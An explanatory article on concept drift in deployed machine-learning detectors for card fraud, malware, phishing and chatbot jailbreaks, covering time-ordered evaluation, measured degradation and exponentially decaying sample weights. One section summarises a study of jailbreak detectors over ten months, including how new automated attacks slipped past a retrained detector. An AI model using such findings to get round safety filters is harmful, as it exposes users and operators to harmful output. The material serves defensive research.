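# Concept drift in deployed machine-learning detectors: exponential forgetting and the memory of past behaviour

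## What a detector learns and how the world changes under it

A detector is a machine-learning model that scores each item it receives and flags the item if the score passes a threshold. The items can be card payments, files, e-mails, user accounts or chatbot prompts, and the detector is meant to flag fraud, malware, phishing, bots or jailbreak attempts (prompts that try to get round a chatbot's safety rules). Engineers train it on past examples, but both the bad behaviour and the ordinary behaviour around it keep changing after deployment, so the detector gets worse. Researchers call these changes in behaviour concept drift. A common remedy is to retrain the model on newer data while giving older data less weight, or none.

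*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, for example, describes in detail how a working system runs. The payment terminal checks the PIN and the balance. A few fixed rules block payments that are plainly fraudulent, and the system authorises the rest. It then adds facts about the cardholder's habits to each payment, such as average weekly spending or the place of the last purchase, and a trained classifier turns all this into a fraud score. Investigators phone the cardholders whose payments score highest and ask whether they made them. They can check about 100 cards a day. The study covered more than 75 million online payments, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent.

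### Learning from past examples

Each training example pairs a list of features x (the amount, the hour, the merchant's country) with a label y, which is 1 for fraud and 0 for a genuine payment. The model f turns x into a score between 0 and 1, and a loss function ℓ measures how wrong that score is. With the common logarithmic loss, a score of 0.9 on a real fraud costs 0.11, while a score of 0.01 on the same fraud costs 4.6. Training is a search for the version of f that makes the average loss over all n examples as small as possible:

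(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Every example counts equally in this sum, so a payment from three years ago affects the model as much as one from yesterday. The operator wants a low loss on future payments, and the past average approximates that loss if past and future payments are independent and identically distributed, meaning that they are independent draws from one fixed probability distribution, P(x, y). In *DRMD*, a study of Android malware detection, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025) point out that this assumption fails there because harmless and malicious apps both keep evolving. It fails for card payments for the same reason. A low average loss on last year's payments may therefore not carry over to future ones, because the distribution may have changed.

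### What can change

Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, define concept drift between two times as a difference in the joint distribution: for some x, P(x, y) at the earlier time is not equal to P(x, y) at the later one. Two ways of factoring the joint distribution show where the difference can sit:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(x) describes which payments occur, P(y) is the share that are fraudulent, and P(y | x) is the probability that a payment with given features is fraudulent.

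Virtual drift is a change in P(x) that leaves P(y | x) unchanged. In December, for example, people buy more and different things, but a given kind of purchase is no more suspicious than in October. In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) measured such changes in Belgian shop payments from the spring of 2015. For every pair of the 92 days, they trained a classifier to tell which of the two days a payment came from. The better the classifier could tell them apart, the more the days differed. The days fell into four groups that matched the calendar: working days, Saturdays (with most Fridays), Sundays and public holidays, and school holidays.

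Virtual drift leaves the right answer for each payment unchanged. It can still make detection worse when payments move into a region where the model had no training examples, as when customers take up a new way of paying. The model's scores there are unreliable. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) calls this expansionary virtual drift.

The share of fraud, P(y), can also change on its own. Suppose that 20% of frauds and 0.1% of genuine payments are large night-time purchases of gift cards. In 100,000 payments with 200 frauds, about 40 frauds and 100 genuine payments fit this description, so such a payment has a 29% probability of being fraud. Now a gang buys a new list of stolen card numbers and doubles the number of frauds without changing its methods. With 80 frauds and 100 genuine payments, the probability rises to about 44%. The ranking of payments by suspicion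 doesn't change, so investigators who check the top 100 cards lose nothing. But a detector trained before the increase still gives these payments a probability of 29%, so a bank that automatically blocks payments above 40% lets through payments it should stop.

As in the gift-card example, a shift in one component usually shifts another. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) use Bayes' rule to make this point in general in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*.

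Real drift is a change in P(y | x), and it does the most direct damage. For example, a two-euro payment to a streaming service might almost always be genuine until thieves start using such payments to test whether stolen cards still work. The same features should then get a higher fraud score. The correct score can also fall. When purchases from foreign web shops become ordinary, a model trained to score them as suspicious raises false alarms. Operators can detect a change in P(x) from the payments alone, but they need labels to detect a change in P(y | x) when the mix of payments stays the same.

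Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, tried to measure the components separately on a public set of card transactions in time order. Of the 376 features, 54% to 70% shifted detectably between the first 60% of the data and four later windows, and the fraud share moved from 4.32% in the first window to 3.13% in the third and 3.75% in the fourth. To look for real drift, Ozechi trained a classifier to tell old payments from new ones, with and without the fraud label among its inputs. The label did not help, which suggests that P(y | x) held steady. This test is weak for fraud because frauds are so rare that a new fraud method could change P(y | x) for a few hundred payments and hardly affect the classifier's overall accuracy.

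Terminology in this field is inconsistent. Ozechi uses "concept drift" only for changes in P(y | x), and Bayram and colleagues list many competing terms, including covariate shift for a change in P(x) and label shift for a change in P(y). A broad definition that covers all of these changes suits an operator better, because a detector can fail under any of them.

### How drift unfolds

Operators see a daily count of correct and false alerts and, some weeks later, customer complaints, but rarely the underlying data distribution. The same amount of drift can look quite different in these records depending on how it unfolds over time.

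In sudden drift, one pattern of behaviour replaces another almost at once. For example, criminals find a hole in a large merchant's checkout on a Monday and are using it widely by Tuesday. The alert count jumps if the detector happens to score the new frauds high, but if it scores them low, the count stays flat and the increase in fraud shows up later, in complaints.

In gradual drift, old and new behaviour coexist for a time. Account takeovers might make up 5% of frauds in March, 30% in May and 90% in September, with stolen card numbers supplying the rest. The detector catches the old frauds as well as ever, so its overall catch rate falls slowly, fluctuating from day to day as the mixture varies. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) distinguishes this from incremental drift, in which a single concept evolves with no distinct before and after.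 Thieves who lower their typical purchase from €400 to €300 and then to €150 produce incremental drift. Fraud scores fall towards the threshold for months while the catch rate barely changes, and then many frauds drop below it within a short time. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give the example of fraudsters who move step by step from stolen cards to virtual cards and bots.

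In recurring drift, an earlier state returns. For example, false alarms rise every December and fall in January, or thieves return to a scheme they dropped two years ago because the defences against it have lapsed. This looks like sudden drift to an operator without records, but the data needed to handle it already exist unless someone has deleted them.

A single unusual day is not drift, and a model should not adapt to it. On that day, though, the operator cannot know whether the change will last. Bayram and colleagues cite a proposal to count a change as drift only if it lasts for at least two points in time. This makes the operator more certain but delays the response.

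### Why detectors are a hard case

Drift is harder to handle in fraud detection than in demand forecasting, where the true figure is known the next day and customers are not trying to fool the forecast. Fraud is also rare. If 0.2% of 200,000 daily payments are fraudulent, there are 400 frauds a day, spread over many schemes, and a new scheme may account for only a dozen of them.

Attackers also adapt on purpose. McFadden and colleagues note that harmless apps change because developers add features, whereas malware changes to look more like harmless apps and escape detection. This kind of drift moves toward the cases the detector handles worst.

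Finally, labels arrive late. Investigators check a few cards and label them within a day or so, but every other payment stays unlabeled until the customer complains or enough time passes for the bank to presume it genuine, which can take a month in the system of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues. The newest payments, which reveal the most about drift, therefore have the fewest labels.

### Two error rates, and why one of them stays fixed

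A detector's false negative rate is the share of bad items it misses, and its false positive rate is the share of good items it flags. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a detector that never flags anything classifies 99.8% of card payments correctly.

Small false positive rates matter because the good items are so many. Take the day with 200,000 payments and 400 frauds, and a detector that catches 320 of the frauds, a false negative rate of 20%:

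| False positive rate | Genuine payments flagged | Share of alerts that are frauds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,980 | 3% |
| 1% | 1,996 | 14% |
| 0.1% | about 200 | 62% |
| 0.01% | about 20 | 94% |

Even a 1% false positive rate would overwhelm a team that can check 100 cards. Malware analysts have a similar problem. McFadden and colleagues cite estimates of up to 10,000 new apps a day on Google's app store and a review capacity of about 80 samples a day at an average company. If a tenth of the apps were malicious, a 1% false positive rate would produce 90 false alarms a day, more than the company could review.

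Moving a detector's threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other, so a false negative rate means little by itself. Suppose that detector A misses 10% of frauds at a false positive rate of 2%, and detector B misses 30% at 0.1%. A misses fewer frauds but raises 3,992 false alarms a day. A fair comparison requires raising A's threshold until it also flags only 0.1% of genuine payments, then counting the frauds it misses. Evaluators therefore fix the false positive rate at a level the operator can tolerate and compare false negative rates there.

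Measures that average over all thresholds can favour a detector whose top alerts are less precise. The most common of them, ROC AUC, is the probability that the detector ranks a random fraud above a random genuine payment. In *Validation strategies*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook that uses simulated payments, deepening a decision tree from 20 levels to 50 raised ROC AUC on later data from 0.739 to 0.788. Average precision, which reflects precision among the highest-ranked payments, fell from 0.392 to 0.309. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found a similar disagreement on real payments. A classifier that learned only from investigators' verdicts had by far the worst ROC AUC of those they compared, yet its top alerts were more precise than those of a classifier that learned from all the available labels.

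Fixing the false positive rate also makes it easier to compare a detector's performance over time. The precision of alerts rises and falls with the amount of fraud. All the classifiers that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues followed through 2014 and 2015 peaked in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards, so the peak is little evidence of whether the models had improved. The false negative rate at a fixed false positive rate does not change merely because fraud becomes more common.

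### Training on the past, testing on the future

Machine-learning studies often shuffle their data and test on a random part of it. In ten-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the shuffled data into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been the test set. This is sound when the data are independent draws from one distribution. Under drift, however, the model trains on data collected after some of its test data, so it can learn about changes that it could not yet have seen in deployment.

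Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, showed how much a random split of the data can inflate a detector's score. They tested two published malware classifiers, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malicious. They measured F1, which combines the share of alerts that are right with the share of malware caught and is at most 1. Cross-validation gave 0.91 for Drebin and 0.83 for MaMaDroid, while training on 2014 and testing on the two later years gave 0.58 and 0.32. Part of that gap may come from the smaller training set, which held one year of apps instead of nine tenths of three years. But tests on malware older than the training data gave 0.76 and 0.49, better than the tests on newer malware. Pendlebury and colleagues suggest this is because malware comes in families, and a training set that already holds one variant makes its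 relatives easy to spot. A random split puts members of the same family in both the training and test sets.

Card fraud comes in bursts. In one public set of card payments, 37.5% of consecutive frauds fall within 60 seconds of each other, according to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), so a random split will often put payments from the same burst in both the training and test sets. Keeping each customer on one side of the split does not solve the problem, because the training data can still include frauds later than some test cases. *ChequeMark* (2026), a study of fraudulent business deposits, split its data by customer and acknowledges that this may have happened.

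The remedy is time-ordered evaluation, which means training on one period and testing on a later one. The Fraud Detection Handbook leaves a gap between the two periods, a week in its example, to represent the delay before labels arrive. It then moves both periods forward in time and repeats the test to get several estimates. The test data also has to contain a realistic mix of good and bad items. When Pendlebury and colleagues kept the time order but used 90% malware in both training and testing, they got F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.96, while a detector that flagged every app would have scored 0.95.

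Dal Pozzolo and colleagues compared two classifiers. One was trained on the most recent week of payments, using labels that no real bank would yet have had, and the other on eight days of payments from a week earlier. The first did better on every measure, which is good evidence that payments drift within weeks.

The operator can leave the model alone, which takes no work now but lets errors grow for as long as behaviour keeps changing. Retraining on all the data collected so far includes the new behaviour but averages it with years of the old. Retraining with forgetting drops old examples or gives them less weight as they age. The model then tracks current behaviour, but it has fewer examples to learn from and gradually loses patterns that may return.

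## How much detectors degrade after deployment

Studies differ widely on how much detectors degrade when they aren't updated. One malware detector lost four points of F1 in a year and a half, while another missed half of all malware two to three years after its training data ended. Some of this variation reflects real differences in degradation, and some comes from how researchers build their tests.

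### Three rules and one score

In 2018 Pendlebury and colleagues formalized two requirements: training data must predate test data, and the share of malware must be realistic. They added a third, that the malicious and harmless apps in each test period must date from that period. Their open-source software, TESSERACT, enforces all three.

Researchers break the rule on matching dates when they take malware from an old archive and harmless apps from a newer one. A classifier can then do well by checking whether an app calls recently added Android functions, which depends on the app's age and not on whether it is malicious. The rule on the malware share matters because removing harmless apps from a test set removes false alarms but no caught malware, so precision and F1 rise although the detector is the same. MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from data that were 86% malware. Pendlebury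 and colleagues chose a malware share of 10% for Android because estimates ranged from 6% to 18.8%.

A test that follows the rules gives one score for each month after training. Area Under Time (AUT) condenses these into a single number:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ [f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁)] / 2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

Here f(xₖ) is the score in month k, usually F1, and N is the number of months. AUT is the average height of the score curve and lies between 0 and 1. A detector with monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 has an AUT of (0.85 + 0.70 + 0.55) / 3 = 0.70. A detector that scores 0.70 in all four months has the same AUT, although an operator would want to replace the declining detector much sooner.

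Over the 24 months after training, a neural network using Drebin's features had an AUT of 0.64, compared with 0.58 for Drebin and 0.32 for MaMaDroid. MaMaDroid's originally published scores were the best of the three.

In 2024 Kan, McFadden, Pendlebury and colleagues extended the test to 259,230 apps, training on 2014 and testing on 2015 to 2018. Cross-validation gave Drebin an F1 of 0.85 and the neural network 0.84. Over 48 months their AUT was 0.50 and 0.49 respectively, so the neural network's advantage disappeared with two more years of testing. Drebin's yearly AUT was 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39, but its quarterly figures were much less steady. They rose from 0.31 in early 2017 to 0.55 in the third quarter of 2018, then dropped to 0.14 in the next quarter.

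Over the four years, Drebin missed 13,251 malicious apps and raised 3,201 false alarms. Kan and colleagues also retrained it on the 2014 data after removing harmless apps until 55% of the training set was malware, which makes a classifier more likely to flag an app as malware. Misses fell to 10,409, but false alarms rose to 12,053 and the AUT rose only from 0.50 to 0.51, so rebalancing the old data recovered almost none of the performance lost to drift.

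### Android malware from 2013 to 2025

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) cover a much longer period in *LAMDA*, a dataset of 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015, for which they had no usable data. The malware includes 1,380 families and about 150,000 samples that fit no known family. They counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and harmless if none did, and discarded the rest.

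They trained four common models on 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for a test with little drift. They then tested the models, without retraining, on 2016–2017 and on 2018–2025. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, did best on the held-back months:

| Test data | F1 | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
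| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The other three models ended between 0.42 and 0.48. The false positive rate did not rise, probably because, as Haque and colleagues suggest, harmless apps changed less than malware did. An operator who watched only the false alarms would not have noticed that the detector had come to miss nearly two thirds of the malware.

F1 dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered in 2019–2022, and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. The standard deviation for 2016–2017 is 28 points, so the average of 0.59 describes neither year well.

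Some of this unevenness may come from the data. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, against the rule that test data should contain a realistic share of malware, but they found too little malware for 2017 and for 2023 to 2025. F1 depends on that share. A detector that misses half of the malware and flags 1.85% of harmless apps has an F1 of 0.66 if half of the apps are malicious, 0.60 if a tenth are, and 0.30 if one in a hundred is. Part of the drop in F1 in 2017 and 2024 could therefore come from the smaller share of malware. The false negative rate does not depend on that share, so its rise is the more reliable result.

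The measured loss also depends on which apps are in the collection. Haque and colleagues ran a similar test on API Graph, an older Android collection that ends in 2018. LightGBM, trained on data from 2012, fell from 0.86 in 2013 to 0.67 in 2014 and then held at 0.68 through 2018. This is a loss of about a fifth, compared with about half for the same kind of model on the other Android collection.

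*Moirae* (2026) compares detectors trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 with a system in which AI agents run each app and judge its behaviour. Between 2017 and 2021, the accuracy of one detector, CL-Malware, fell from 92.5% to 61.5%, and the F1 of another, DroidEvolver, fell from 0.92 to 0.60. The agents had no labelled malware to train on, and their accuracy stayed between 87% and 92%, though by 2021 they caught only about 77% of the malware because some apps never showed their malicious behaviour during the run. The comparison probably overstates the agents' advantage, because a system published in 2026 may well use language models whose training text covers malware from 2017 to 2021, which would break the rule on time order.

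### Phishing links

Fernando and Komninos (2026) tested phishing detection in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, using about 10,000 web addresses from each of four datasets, dated 2016, 2019, 2021 and 2024. They computed up to 75 features of each address, such as its characters, domain and redirects, and trained a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees. The table gives the share of phishing addresses it caught, with the false positive rate in brackets. Where training and test years match, the figures come from ten-fold cross-validation.

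| Trained on | Tested on 2016 | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 86.3% (10.8%) | 56.2% (21.4%) | 65.9% (33.4%) | 56.9% (19.3%) |
| 2019 | – | 83.1% (14.2%) | 75.9% (21.5%) | 68.1% (19.7%) |
| 2021 | – | – | 78.4% (16.9%) | 68.9% (19.7%) |

The 2016 detector's detection rate rose in 2021, but its false positive rate jumped too. Flagging a third of all addresses at random would catch about a third of the phishing, so the gap between the two rates is a better measure than the detection rate alone. That gap was 75.5 percentage points on the 2016 data, 34.8 in 2019, 32.5 in 2021 and 37.6 in 2024. By this measure, the detector had lost about half its power by 2019 and was no worse in 2024.

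Newer training data helped, but by uneven amounts. On the 2021 addresses, the gap was 32.5 points for the model trained on 2016 data and 54.4 points for the model trained on 2019 data. On the 2024 addresses, training on 2021 data instead of 2019 data raised the gap by less than a point.

These numbers probably overstate drift. The datasets come from different repositories, so moving a detector from one to the next also changes how the addresses were collected. Cross-validation inflates the same-year scores as well. None of these models is close to usable, because even the best flags more than a tenth of harmless addresses.

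### Jailbreak prompts over ten months

Chatbot operators face the same problem on a shorter timescale. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from real conversations with a chatbot, but most of the jailbreaks are reconstructed. The researchers recovered 76 jailbreak texts from archived copies of a website where users voted on them, drew ten for each day, and attached a different harmful request to each draw. Half of the time they drew in proportion to total votes, to imitate casual users, and otherwise in proportion to recent gains in votes, to imitate users who follow the latest trend. They also collected about 900 jailbreaks from forums and similar sites and checked these by hand.

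A small language model trained to detect jailbreaks on the first month of data, and never updated, missed 0.2% of them at the start and 5.5% nine months later, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This decline is mild compared with the Android results, but it means that about 27 times as many jailbreaks got past the detector.

They then compared this fixed detector with two that they retrained every week. For one, they used the correct human label of every prompt seen so far, which no operator could afford. The other used the detector's own labels: each week's model classified the new prompts, and the next model trained on those verdicts as if they were true. Over the whole period the detectors missed these shares of jailbreaks:

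| Detector | Missed at 1% false positives | Missed at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Weekly retraining, human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Weekly retraining, own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The detector's own labels worked as well as human ones because the drift was slow. A new jailbreak resembled the old ones closely enough for last week's model to classify it correctly, and the next model could then learn from it. Repetition in the data also helped. The dataset drew on 76 texts thousands of times, so many of the attacks a retrained detector had to classify were already in its training data with a different request attached.

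Piet and colleagues found that retraining a detector on its own labels no longer matched retraining on human labels when the first model had only a week of human-labelled data. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, the detector retrained on its own labels missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining, 4.4% with monthly retraining and 4.5% with retraining every two months, which is also what it missed with no retraining. With human labels, it missed between 0.2% and 0.4%. They also tried to save computation by retraining only on the prompts about which the model was least certain. With the most uncertain half of the data, the detector missed 2.2% at a false positive rate of 1%, slightly more than the detector that they never retrained.

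The weekly retrained detector did worse when new kinds of attack appeared suddenly. The researchers generated two kinds of automated attack that do not occur in the dataset, and the detector caught 10% and 14% of the prompts that had drawn a harmful answer. A slower check, which tests whether a suspect prompt also makes a model answer other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%. It misses more of the ordinary jailbreaks, but its performance did not change over the ten months because it tests a prompt's effect rather than its wording.

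Each retraining gave equal weight to all the data collected up to that week, with no exponential forgetting, so we can't tell from this experiment whether giving old prompts less weight would have helped or hurt. There was little reason to forget in this setting, because Piet and colleagues assume that the correct label of a prompt never changes. This makes all the drift virtual, so an old example never becomes wrong. They also assume that attackers don't know about the detector. The drawback they mention is that retraining takes more computation as the training set grows.

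### Slow averages and sudden failures

The gentlest decline in these studies is on Windows malware. *AsmRAG* (Karbab, 2026) trained detectors on programs first seen before June 2022 and tested them on programs from June 2023 to December 2024, split by date into four equal parts. A LightGBM model on standard file features had F1 scores of 0.948, 0.936, 0.922 and 0.905 across the four parts. A neural network that treats the file as an image fell from 0.932 to 0.898, and Karbab's own system, which compares a program's functions with a library of known malicious code, fell from 0.968 to 0.951.

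The smoothness is probably due to Karbab's choice of malware. His training and test samples all come from the same 17 families, and he left out packed programs, whose code is compressed or encrypted to hide it. His test therefore covers changes in known families but not the arrival of new ones.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a 14-month test on another Windows collection that examined new malware families. A LightGBM model was trained on the first three months, and its thresholds stayed fixed. Families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The model detected 70% to 96% of samples from these families, compared with 97% to 99% for families in its training data. ROC AUC never fell below 0.9986, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the lower detection rate for new families.

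The false-alarm rate also drifted. The threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. A company that scans 100,000 harmless files a day would get 620 false alarms a day in the worse month, instead of the 100 it had planned for. Monthly retraining kept the rate between 0.03% and 0.19% in all but one month, and in the last two months it raised the share of malware caught from 96.2% to 99.5%.

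Accuracy can also fall sharply for one malware family while staying high for others. Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, took the six largest families in a recent Windows collection and trained a small decision tree to tell each one from harmless files. Every two months they trained a new tree on the latest two months of data and tested it on the next two. Accuracy stayed around 98% for xmrig, berbew, expiro and cosmu, but for wacatac it dropped to 60% in the middle of the year despite the regular retraining. The average over these five families is about 90%, high enough to hide the drop. The trees had only ten features and at most six levels, so a larger model might have held up better.

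Kalný and colleagues also tested whether how much a tree's rules changed from one period to the next could serve as an early warning. Larger changes tended to precede a rise in accuracy for the wacatac family (correlation 0.8 with the next change in accuracy) but a fall for cosmu (−0.85). This makes it hard for an operator to rely on such a warning alone to decide when to retrain.

Android families also differ in how much they change. Haque and colleagues found only ten families that appear in every year of their collection up to 2024. Six of these, including airpush and smsreg, kept much the same features from year to year. The features of umpay, fakeapp and dnotua changed abruptly, especially around 2017 and 2018.

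Differences between families help explain why some declines are smooth and others sudden. A detector might miss 2% of the malware from known families and 20% of the malware from new ones. If new families supply 1.3% of the malware, it misses 2.2% overall. If their share rises to 18%, it misses 5.2%, even though it has not got worse on any family. The overall miss rate rises gradually if that share grows over a year, and abruptly if one campaign from a new family floods the network in a week. The recoveries in the Android data could have the same cause, if older families become common again.

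An overall score can't separate these cases, so an operator needs the false negative rate for each family, measured at a threshold with a recently checked false positive rate. It is harder to tell from these results how much old data to keep. Kalný and colleagues trained their trees on only two months of data, while the jailbreak detector was trained on all past data, and neither study tested whether keeping more or less data would change accuracy.

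## How exponentially decaying weights work

An operator who retrains a detector has to decide how much old examples should count. Exponential forgetting sets their weight with one number, the half-life. With a half-life of 30 days, a payment from 30 days ago counts half as much as one from today, one from 60 days ago a quarter as much, and one from a year ago about 1/4,600 as much.

### The weight and the training loss

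An example of age a gets the weight

w(a) = λ^a = 2^(−a/h)

where h is the half-life and λ, the forgetting factor, is the number by which every weight shrinks in each period. The two are linked by λ = 2^(−1/h). A half-life of 30 days gives λ = 0.977 per day, so each example loses 2.3% of its weight every day. This percentage, 1 − λ, is the decay rate. If λ is 1, nothing is forgotten.

The weights multiply the losses of the individual examples, and training minimises the weighted average:

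Σ λ^(aᵢ) · ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) / Σ λ^(aᵢ)

Suppose that thieves began testing stolen cards 30 days ago with two-euro payments to a streaming service. All such payments were genuine before then, and 20% have been fraudulent since. A model trained on three years of equally weighted data estimates a fraud share of 0.5% for these payments. With a 30-day half-life, the last 30 days hold half of the total weight, so the estimate rises to 10%, which is still half the current share.

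Researchers write the same weight in several ways. Many use exp(−a/τ), where τ is the age at which the weight has fallen to 37%. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this form to decide how often a language model in training should revisit old attempts at a task. It gives the conversion h = τ · ln 2, so a 30-day half-life means a τ of about 43 days. Gama and colleagues cite another form from the machine-learning literature, exp(−λj), for an example that is j steps old. Here λ is a rate, and 0 means no forgetting. If an operator copies λ = 0.02 from such a paper into software that expects a forgetting factor, yesterday's data will count for 2% of today's.

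Control engineers use the forgetting factor to track machines whose behaviour changes as they run. Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011), in the textbook *Adaptive Control*, give typical values of 0.95 to 0.99 per measurement, or half-lives of about 14 to 69 measurements. In machine learning, Klinkenberg, in *Predicting Phases in Business Cycles Under Concept Drift*, traces age weighting to work from 1996 and 1997, some of it on systems that filter documents by a reader's interests. Klinkenberg (2004), in *Learning drifting concepts*, compared weighting examples with selecting them, using support vector machines (classifiers that look for the widest gap between two classes). Exponential weighting assumes that drift does not reverse, so newer examples always matter more than older ones. The business-cycle paper states this assumption, which fails when drift recurs.

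### What a half-life amounts to

Four quantities help an operator judge a half-life. Suppose that n examples arrive in each period and that the archive goes back many half-lives.

The total weight is the sum of a geometric series, n(1 + λ + λ² + …) = n/(1 − λ). For a 30-day half-life this is about 44n, so the whole archive has the same total weight as about 44 days of new data.

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an estimate with the same variance. If N independent measurements each have variance σ², their plain average has variance σ²/N. A weighted average has variance σ² · Σw²/(Σw)². Setting the two equal gives

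N_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The squared weights also form a geometric series, which adds up to n/(1 − λ²). Dividing the squared total weight by this sum gives the effective sample size, N_eff = n(1 + λ)/(1 − λ), or about 87 days' data for a 30-day half-life. This is almost twice the total weight, which depends on the arbitrary choice of giving the newest example a weight of 1. Doubling every weight doubles the total but leaves N_eff unchanged, so N_eff is the better guide to how much data the model has.

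The weighted average age of the data is λ/(1 − λ), or about 43 days. This is longer than the half-life because a few very old examples raise the average.

Examples of age a or more carry a share λ^a = 2^(−a/h) of the total weight, the same formula as for the weight of a single example of age a. With a 30-day half-life, data at least 90 days old carry one eighth of the total weight.

| Half-life | λ per day | Total weight, in days' data | Effective sample size, in days' data | Average age | Weight on data 90 or more days old |
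|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.906 | 11 | 20 | 10 days | 0.01% |
| 30 days | 0.977 | 44 | 87 | 43 days | 12.5% |
| 90 days | 0.992 | 130 | 260 | 129 days | 50% |
| 365 days | 0.998 | 527 | 1,053 | 526 days | 84% |

With a short archive of T days, the effective sample size is multiplied by (1 − λ^T)/(1 + λ^T), so a bank with only 90 days of data and a 30-day half-life has 67 effective days instead of 87. The formula also assumes independent examples, so it overstates the effective number of frauds, which come in bursts. Because the classes are so unequal, the operator should count each one separately. At a 30-day half-life, a bank with 400 frauds a day has about 34,600 effective frauds, while a scheme that supplies a dozen a day has about 1,040.

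The effective number of results, N_eff, also determines how sure an operator can be that a detector has got worse. In *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, Pesaranghader, Viktor and Paquet (2017) record whether each recent prediction was right, give newer results more weight, and raise an alarm when the weighted accuracy falls too far below its best value so far. The alarm requires a drop of √(ln(1/δ) / (2·N_eff)), where δ is the tolerated risk of a false alarm. With 87 effective results and δ = 1%, weighted accuracy has to fall by 16 percentage points. In their tests, exponential weights often detected drift faster than linear weights, but also raised more false alarms.

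### Retraining with sample weights

The most direct way to apply the weights is to keep an archive of labelled examples and train a new model on it at regular intervals. Before each training run, the operator computes each example's weight from its age and passes the weights to the training program. Most programs for decision trees, logistic regression and neural networks accept sample weights and multiply each example's loss by its weight.

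Examples older than ten half-lives hold about 0.1% of the total weight. With a 30-day half-life, an operator can therefore leave anything older than 300 days out of the archive and hardly change the model.

Neural networks train on small random batches, so an operator can draw examples with probability proportional to their weight instead of weighting the loss. This gives the same loss on average but adds some sampling noise. *A Set-Sequence Model for Time Series* (2025) uses this method for a mortgage risk model that is refitted every year with a half-life of 24 months. A stretch of data from four years ago is then a quarter as likely to enter a batch as one from the latest month. The refitted model did better than one that was never retrained and one retrained with equal weights.

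Zhukov, Sidorov and Foley (2016), in *Random Forest Based Approach for Concept Drift Handling*, use exponentially decaying weights in a forest of 30 decision trees. When new data arrive, their method replaces the worst trees with new ones trained on samples weighted by exp(−αt). On a standard dataset of forest types, it reached an accuracy of 0.63, against 0.54 for a forest that only replaced its worst trees and 0.81 for another ensemble. The method also gave more influence to trees that had done well on similar cases, so the gain over the simpler forest may not come from the sample weights.

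Retraining works with any type of model, and the operator can try a different half-life at any time. However, the operator must store the archive and process it again at every retraining.

### Updating running statistics

For some models the operator doesn't have to keep the old examples. Each period multiplies every old weight by the same factor λ, so any weighted sum over the old examples is also multiplied by λ. The operator can multiply the stored sum by λ, add the new examples' contributions and then discard those examples. Linear decay, which Gama and colleagues also describe, doesn't allow this shortcut. If weights fall from 100 by one point a day, examples aged 10 and 20 days have weights of 90 and 80. Ten days later their weights are 80 and 70, so the ratio between them has changed and no single factor can update the old sum.

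The simplest case is an average, such as a customer's typical spending. The operator stores a weighted sum S and a total weight W, and in each period computes

S ← λS + (sum of the new values)
W ← λW + (number of new values)

The weighted average is S/W.

Schneider, Ertel and Ramos (2016), in *Expected Similarity Estimation for Large-Scale Batch and Streaming Anomaly Detection*, built a detector on an exponentially weighted average. It turns each observation into a long list of numbers, keeps a running average of these lists to represent normal behaviour, and scores a new observation by its similarity to that average. Each new observation moves the average towards itself by a fixed fraction γ of the difference between the two, which is exponential forgetting with λ = 1 − γ.

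That version gives the first observation too much weight. The average starts at the first observation, which therefore enters with a weight of 1, while every later observation enters with a weight of γ. If γ is 0.023, the first observation still makes up half of the average after 30 more have arrived. Storing S and W separately avoids the problem because W is small at first, so the early average adjusts quickly.

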